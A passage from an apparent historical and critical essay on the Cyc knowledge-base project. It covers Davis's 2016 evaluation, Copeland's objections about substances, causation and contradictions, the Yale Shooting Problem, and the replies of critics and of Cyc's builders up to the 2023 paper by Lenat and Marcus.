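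Lenat and Marcus wrote in 2023 that games and language-processing software had sped up work on Cyc, but that a person still checked each axiom before it went into the knowledge base.

### Did anyone use it?

The "better" outcome did not depend on counts. It required other AI researchers to want Cyc's knowledge base, and that is easier to check.

Ernest Davis, a New York University computer scientist who studies common-sense reasoning, assessed Cyc in *Evaluating CYC* (Davis 2016). By then, outsiders could get large parts of the system. The public version, OpenCyc, had 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, mostly about which categories fall under which. A fuller version for researchers had 500,000 concepts and five million facts. Davis listed several successful uses, including one in intelligence analysis, but found that few researchers outside the company had used Cyc. Researchers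 who needed knowledge about the world turned instead to Wikipedia or to WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. Davis compared this to mathematicians ignoring the standard algebra software and trying to get their answers from Wikipedia.

Davis thought researchers might be neglecting something valuable in Cyc and that a proper evaluation could show it, but such an evaluation was hard to design. People wrote Cyc's assertions by hand, so nearly all of them were presumably true, and checking a sample would reveal little. The important question was how much common sense was missing, and nobody knew how much there was in total. Davis asked whether the 400 sample articles of the 1985 plan were still a goal and whether anyone could estimate the work left. He also noted that Cyc's customers had kept paying for thirty years and so must have been reasonably satisfied, though outsiders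 couldn't tell what they were satisfied with.

On this evidence, the group did not reach the "better" outcome. The "best" outcome was set for 2015, when people were buying computers and phones without thinking about Cyc. MIT Technology Review's 2016 headline, *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, reflects the delay. Marcus told the magazine, "I don't know what will emerge, but I am eager to see."

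### The defense of 2023, and models trained on text

By 2023, large language models, which are trained to predict text, were the obvious challenge to Cyc. Lenat and Marcus responded in the paper on trustworthy AI, published the year Lenat died. They listed sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, such as explaining its reasoning step by step, weighing arguments for and against, and keeping track of the context in which a statement holds. They argued that Cyc had many of these abilities and that language models were weak in them. They recommended combining the two, so that Cyc could check the model's output and give it true statements to train on, while the model could translate English into CycL and propose new assertions.

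This is a serious case for explicit reasoning, but it differs from the one made in the 1980s, when Lenat ruled out reading as a way for a program to get its first common sense. Lenat and Marcus later proposed that a program that had learned from text, without Cyc's axioms, should help Cyc to read.

Early models seem to be mixed evidence against the original argument. Somebody put Pratt's 1994 questions to ChatGPT, and members of a programming forum discussed the answers in *AI humor of the day*, an undated thread. They laughed at its answer that San Francisco is not west of New York, but one member, who mistook the replies for Cyc's own from 1994, had called them "pretty impressive". Both reactions seem fair, because the model could attempt the whole list, which Cyc could not, but it made mistakes that no adult would make.

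Language models have improved greatly since then, and current ones answer everyday questions like Pratt's with few mistakes. They first learn from enormous amounts of text, rather than from a million hand-written axioms, and people then train them further by writing and grading answers. The strong form of Lenat's argument is therefore wrong, because manual entry was not the only way for a computer to acquire broad common sense.

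A language model may answer a question correctly and then fail on a reworded version of it, whereas a person who knows that food is not drink still knows it when the wording changes. Lenat and Marcus could cite this as the kind of unreliability they had warned about. But outsiders had little basis for judging whether Cyc was any more dependable, because the Cyc team, as Davis found in 2016, had published very few examples of problems the system could handle.

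## How reviewers and critics answered, 1990 to 1997

Most of the published criticism responded to the group's 1990 book, *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*, rather than to the two papers. Ken Levine reviewed the book in AI Magazine, and in 1993 the journal Artificial Intelligence published six more reviews. Mark Tuttle's also covered a book on common-sense reasoning by Ernest Davis. The other five, according to dblp's *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 61*, were by Charles Elkan with Russell Greiner, Drew McDermott, Robert Neches, Douglas Skuce and John Sowa. The six reviews fill 90 pages, and Guha and Lenat's reply, "Re: CycLing Paper Reviews", fills another 26.

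The philosopher Jack Copeland dealt more directly with the midterm report. In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), he examined how Cyc handled substances, causes, change over time and contradictions, and found the solutions "disappointingly weak". He criticized the book's treatment of substances. For causes and change, he used the midterm report and Guha's technical report on defaults. His references don't include the Communications paper.

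### Is gold a set?

Lenat and Guha distinguished substances, which stay the same kind of thing when divided, from individual objects, which don't. If you saw a piece of wood in half, you have two pieces of wood, but if you saw a table in half, you don't have two tables. The test works only down to a certain grain size, below which the pieces are too small to be wood.

They applied the same test to events. Walking is a process because any minute of a ten-minute walk is also walking. Walking to the mailbox fails the test, since its first minute is not a walk to the mailbox. In the book, people and physical objects also counted as events, since they begin, continue and end. Cyc could attach different assertions to different stretches of a person's life, such as childhood and adulthood. When something changed, Cyc kept the old assertion and added a new one.

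What is gold itself, as opposed to a particular piece of it? The book's answer was that the substance is the set of all its instances, which would include every nugget, ring and gold tooth. Copeland raised seven objections:

- A company can own the manufacturing rights to a substance, but nobody can own the manufacturing rights to a set.
- The element einsteinium came into existence in the twentieth century, but sets have no beginning or end. The book itself said that they "last forever in their Platonic universe".
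- Any two sets can be multiplied to give the set of all pairs with one member from each. Nobody can multiply two substances.
- "Gold is valuable" implies that Copeland's belt buckle would have been valuable if it had been gold. "Every member of the set of gold things is valuable" implies nothing about the buckle, which isn't in the set.
- A gold nugget may contain quartz. If the nugget is an instance of gold, it is equally an instance of quartz, and two distinct substances overlap. If only the pure gold inside it is an instance, somebody has to say whether gold split by a thin layer of quartz is one instance or two.
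- A set with one more member is a different set, but one more gold ring would not make gold a different substance.
- Suppose that all the gold in the universe vanished except Copeland's teeth, and that all his teeth were pure gold. The set of gold things would then be the set of his teeth, so gold would be the same thing as his teeth.

He also considered replacing the set with a single scattered object made of all the world's gold. Such an object could come into existence, be owned and be valuable, but the cases of the buckle and the teeth would still be problems.

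These are good objections to what the book said, but they are weaker as objections to the program. Most of them require a Cyc collection to be a mathematical set, and Lenat and Guha were inconsistent about that. The midterm report likens collections to natural kinds in one place and calls them abstract sets in another. A natural kind can gain and lose instances and remain the same kind, and two different kinds can have the same instances. In the program, gold and Copeland's teeth would be two units with different assertions attached. Cyc would treat them as the same only if somebody entered a rule that collections with the same instances are identical.

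The quartz objection doesn't depend on sets, but Cyc's own test for substances partly answers it. The nugget is not a piece of gold because some portions of it are quartz, but any portion of the pure gold inside it is a piece of gold. A program can decide whether something is gold without counting its portions, whose number is indefinite. However, a strict test would also exclude most gold rings, which contain other metals.

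Copeland predicted that Cyc's "shoddy ontology" would do little harm while the knowledge base was small but would disrupt the system as it grew. The failures that outsiders reported don't test this prediction well. When Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994, for instance, he mostly found missing facts, not confusions about what a substance is. In his 1995 retrospective, Lenat generally answered such criticism by saying that the group had aimed to represent the common cases of substances, time and causality. That is a reasonable aim for engineers, but it doesn't settle how often the uncommon cases come up.

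### Labeling causes

Lenat and Guha represented "X causes Y" as two statements joined together:

(X → Y) ∧ causal('X → Y')

The first part means that if X is true, Y is true. The second part labels that implication as causal. If X is "there is water in the fuel" and Y is "the engine misfires", the formula means that the water causes the misfiring. The label is needed because many true implications aren't causal. For example, a storm may follow whenever the barometer falls, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm.

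Copeland objected that the label was only a tag and didn't explain what people know when they know that one thing causes another. He also thought it was a bad match for the logical arrow. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever Y is true, whatever X is. Since you will die one day, it is true that if you eat eggs Benedict again you will die, and also true that if you don't, you will die.

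His main example is a french fry that Freddie squashed with a fork. Dan's foot would have squashed it too, but never came down on it. Because the fry is squashed, the implication "if Dan's foot descends on the fry, the fry squashes" is true, and a descending foot is the right sort of event to squash a fry. Someone who thinks causation involves nothing more therefore has no reason not to label the implication causal, and Cyc ends up with a cause that never occurred. If Cyc then reasons backward from the squashed fry, it may conclude that Dan stepped on it.

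But the example works only if causation involves nothing further. Requiring a cause to have happened would rule Dan out as a cause, since his foot never came down. If he had stepped on the fry just after the fork hit it, requiring causes to come before their effects would rule him out too. The case is harder if the foot and the fork come down together and the fork arrives first, because Dan's foot is already descending when the fork squashes the fry, and would have squashed it a moment later. To rule him out then, a program has to represent the steps between a cause and its effect, such as the foot touching the fry.

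The objection is also weaker against general rules. "Whenever a foot descends on a french fry, the fry squashes" does not become true just because one fry is squashed. The problem arises when Cyc has to identify the cause of a particular event, and Copeland was right that the label alone can't do this. Any information Cyc has about causes must come from other assertions about how labeled implications work.

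### The loaded gun

Guha wanted to use these causal labels to solve the Yale Shooting Problem, a well-known puzzle about change. When something happens, a program has to work out what changed and what stayed the same. Most things stay the same, so programs use defaults such as "a loaded gun stays loaded" and "a living person stays alive". Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott (later one of the book's reviewers) presented the puzzle in 1986 and used it to show that such defaults can conflict.

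In Copeland's version, an assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and fires at Freda's head at point-blank range. The program knows that anyone shot in the head with a loaded gun dies. Two accounts fit what it has been told:

1. The gun stayed loaded, so Freda is dead. This makes an exception to the default that living people stay alive.
2. Freda stayed alive, so the gun must have become unloaded during the wait. This makes an exception to the default that loaded guns stay loaded.

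Any person would choose the first account. But each account makes exactly one exception, so a program that looks for the fewest exceptions can't choose between them.

Guha proposed that Cyc instead look for the fewest changes without a known cause. Cyc has a causal rule that shooting a person with a loaded gun kills that person, so it can explain Freda's death. Nothing in the story would explain the gun becoming unloaded. The first account therefore has no unexplained changes and the second has one, so Cyc chooses the first.

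Copeland thought this worked only if the staff kept certain facts out of Cyc. If Cyc also knows that removing the bullets from a gun causes it to be unloaded, then Cyc has a causal rule for each change, and the tie returns. Nobody in the story removes any bullets, but he thought this made no difference, because the story also doesn't say that the gun was loaded when the assassin fired it.

This reply seems too quick. In the story, someone fires at Freda, and in the first account the gun is still loaded by default, so that account already contains everything needed to explain her death. The second account needs an extra event that nobody has mentioned. If Cyc treats a change as explained only when its cause occurs in the same account, Guha's method gives the right answer even with the rule about bullets. Copeland's objection defeats a looser version of the method, in which a change counts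 as explained if the knowledge base contains a suitable rule.

His second objection is harder to answer. Cyc has to determine whether a change has a known cause, and it can't do this just by searching for the label "causal". It may contain the statement that the lights in Freda's digital watch did *not* cause the gun to be unloaded, which includes the label but explains nothing. So Cyc has to prove that something caused the change. It may contain only the statement that one of two things did, without specifying which. Anyone could conclude from this that the change had a cause, but Cyc might not, because its general inference was complete only for Horn clauses.

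### Living with contradictions

Cyc was designed to handle conflicting defaults, but a large knowledge base may also contain contradictions that Cyc can't resolve. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Copeland pointed out that the derivation can take only a few steps, even for a program restricted to Horn clauses. Suppose the knowledge base contains both "the gun is loaded" and "the gun is not loaded". An implication with a false condition counts as true, so "the gun is not loaded" implies "if the gun is loaded, the world ended ten minutes ago". Together with "the gun is loaded", this implies that the world ended ten minutes ago.

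Cyc's first defense was to trace the two conflicting statements back to their premises and reject one of those. If it could not determine which premise to reject, it compared the two arguments, favoring shorter arguments and those with more of a causal flavor. Copeland thought little of these preferences. The argument about the end of the world takes at most three steps, so a preference for short arguments would not stop it.

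In a 1991 essay, "On the Thresholds of Knowledge", Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had considered what would happen if neither defense worked. They did not expect a very large knowledge base ever to be consistent throughout. They compared it to a set of separately supported buttes (steep, isolated hills), where a tremor under one need not bring down the others. Copeland answered, "This looks like quicksand to me." Conclusions drawn in one part of Cyc were available to every other part, so he expected the damage from a contradiction to spread. He warned that Cyc would answer yes to any question within the damaged area, and he asked readers to imagine such a program in charge of missiles.

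The warning overlooks how the 1990 design handles conflicting arguments. If a contradiction yields an argument that the world has ended, it also yields an equally short argument that the world has not ended. Under the argumentation axiom, Cyc draws no conclusion when neither argument is better. Failing to answer makes a program less useful, but it is less dangerous than accepting every conclusion. This protection works only if Cyc finds both arguments. By 1995 the group had also divided much of its new work among hundreds of contexts, which resembled Lenat and Feigenbaum's separate buttes more than the single integrated whole that Copeland described.

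### Was the schedule credible?

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, wrote the best-known criticism of the group's ambitions. His 38-page response to Lenat and Feigenbaum's essay appeared directly after it in Artificial Intelligence. In a passage that Copeland quotes, Smith complained that Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed, in a fairly short time, "to accomplish what others spend lives on", though he did not accuse them of thinking that ontology was already solved.

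Lenat had recorded that the project spent most of its first five years devising an ontology. Copeland thought this work had "hardly scratched the surface", so he was alarmed by the plan in the 1990 book, which set aside only 20 percent of the project's effort for further thought about fundamentals and shifted the emphasis to entering knowledge. The book also predicted that, early in the twenty-first century, the system would match a person in the range and detail of its knowledge.

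According to Copeland, the book put the project's chance of success at 50 to 60 percent. That estimate is far more optimistic than the "little chance" Lenat remembered from 1984, though still modest. Copeland saw little reason to take any figure seriously, because the project depended on the assumption that a computer can be organized to show general intelligence, and nobody knew whether that was true.

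He also questioned Lenat and Guha's claim, made in describing their "good" outcome, that failure would at least teach researchers something about the symbolic approach. He wrote that the project might collapse because the work was too difficult, "leaving us little the wiser" about whether its basic assumptions were true. This is a fair point, because a team that runs out of time after entering a small part of what it planned learns little about what the complete system could have done.

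Smith and Copeland were right to doubt the timetable, but the unfinished philosophical groundwork they cited only partly explains why the forecast failed. Even if the group had settled philosophical questions such as what gold is, the forecast would still have failed as long as Cyc could not learn by reading.

### Puzzles and patches

John McCarthy, whose work the group had drawn on for its defaults, was more conciliatory. His files include a February 1990 note, *Conciliating approaches to AI*, addressed to Lenat and Guha, about Smith's then-unpublished article. McCarthy called the article polemical but found Smith's "situated" approach, which emphasizes how meaning depends on circumstances, largely compatible with theirs. Cyc had recently adopted more logic, and both its builders and the logicians were working on ways to represent context.

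To help the two sides make progress, the note also suggests that critics of an approach look for the easiest problem it can't solve. Its supporters should try to solve that problem, then look for the easiest one that the critics' approach can't solve. The Yale Shooting Problem had already led to better logical accounts of change, and McCarthy's puzzle about Wellington hearing of Napoleon's death had helped advance Cyc. The note includes a request for Smith, or someone else who shared his approach, to provide the simplest possible problem that required it.

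Deniz Yuret, then at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, doubted that such arguments could settle much. In the introduction to *The binding roots of symbolic AI* (1996), the review that includes his account of Cyc's two levels, he wrote that supporters of a method can usually meet a counterexample with a small patch, after which someone finds another counterexample. The arguments over french fries and loaded guns fit this description. An extra condition on causes handles the first french fry example, but a slightly different example gets around the condition.

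Yuret did sympathize with the problem Cyc was meant to solve. He gave the example of ZOOKEEPER, a small textbook program with rules about animals that fly and lay eggs. It can't answer a question about where the eggs are before the animal lays them, although any five-year-old could. He concluded that Cyc had "a respectable goal but inadequate methodology", and blamed three principles: stating all knowledge explicitly, putting it all in one uniform framework and relying mainly on deduction.

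Yuret argued that Cyc's specialized reasoners were no exception to the second principle. He said they only reimplemented the same general framework, because the group had divided them by the form of a statement rather than by its subject. He wanted a system that could also imagine a situation and inspect the result using something like the machinery of perception. To find out whether a sofa will fit through a door, for example, a person may picture turning the sofa rather than deduce the answer from axioms.

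Lenat and Guha had already rejected this kind of complaint in their book. They agreed that Cyc only pushed tokens around, but replied that "that's all that cognition is". Yuret answered that the founders of formal logic had not meant it as a theory of thinking, though he admitted that this did not prove it inadequate as one. He also praised Cyc as a bold attempt of the kind he thought necessary for breakthroughs. He said it had pushed symbolic methods to their limits and uncovered problems that appear only as the amount of knowledge grows.

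By then, Yuret reported, the typical AI researcher regarded Cyc as a failed project. Guha, who left in 1994, told an interviewer in 1995 that the group was killing itself to create "a pale shadow of what had been promised". He thought the attempt to build a system with real common sense had failed, though Cyc might still prove useful in commercial work such as data mining. Lenat wrote in 1996 that the gamble "has begun to pay off", and listed applications such as combining databases and retrieving captioned pictures. The two men had similar views of Cyc's commercial prospects but disagreed about whether it was still on the way to common sense. Guha's judgment is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding, because he had co-written both of the 1990 papers.
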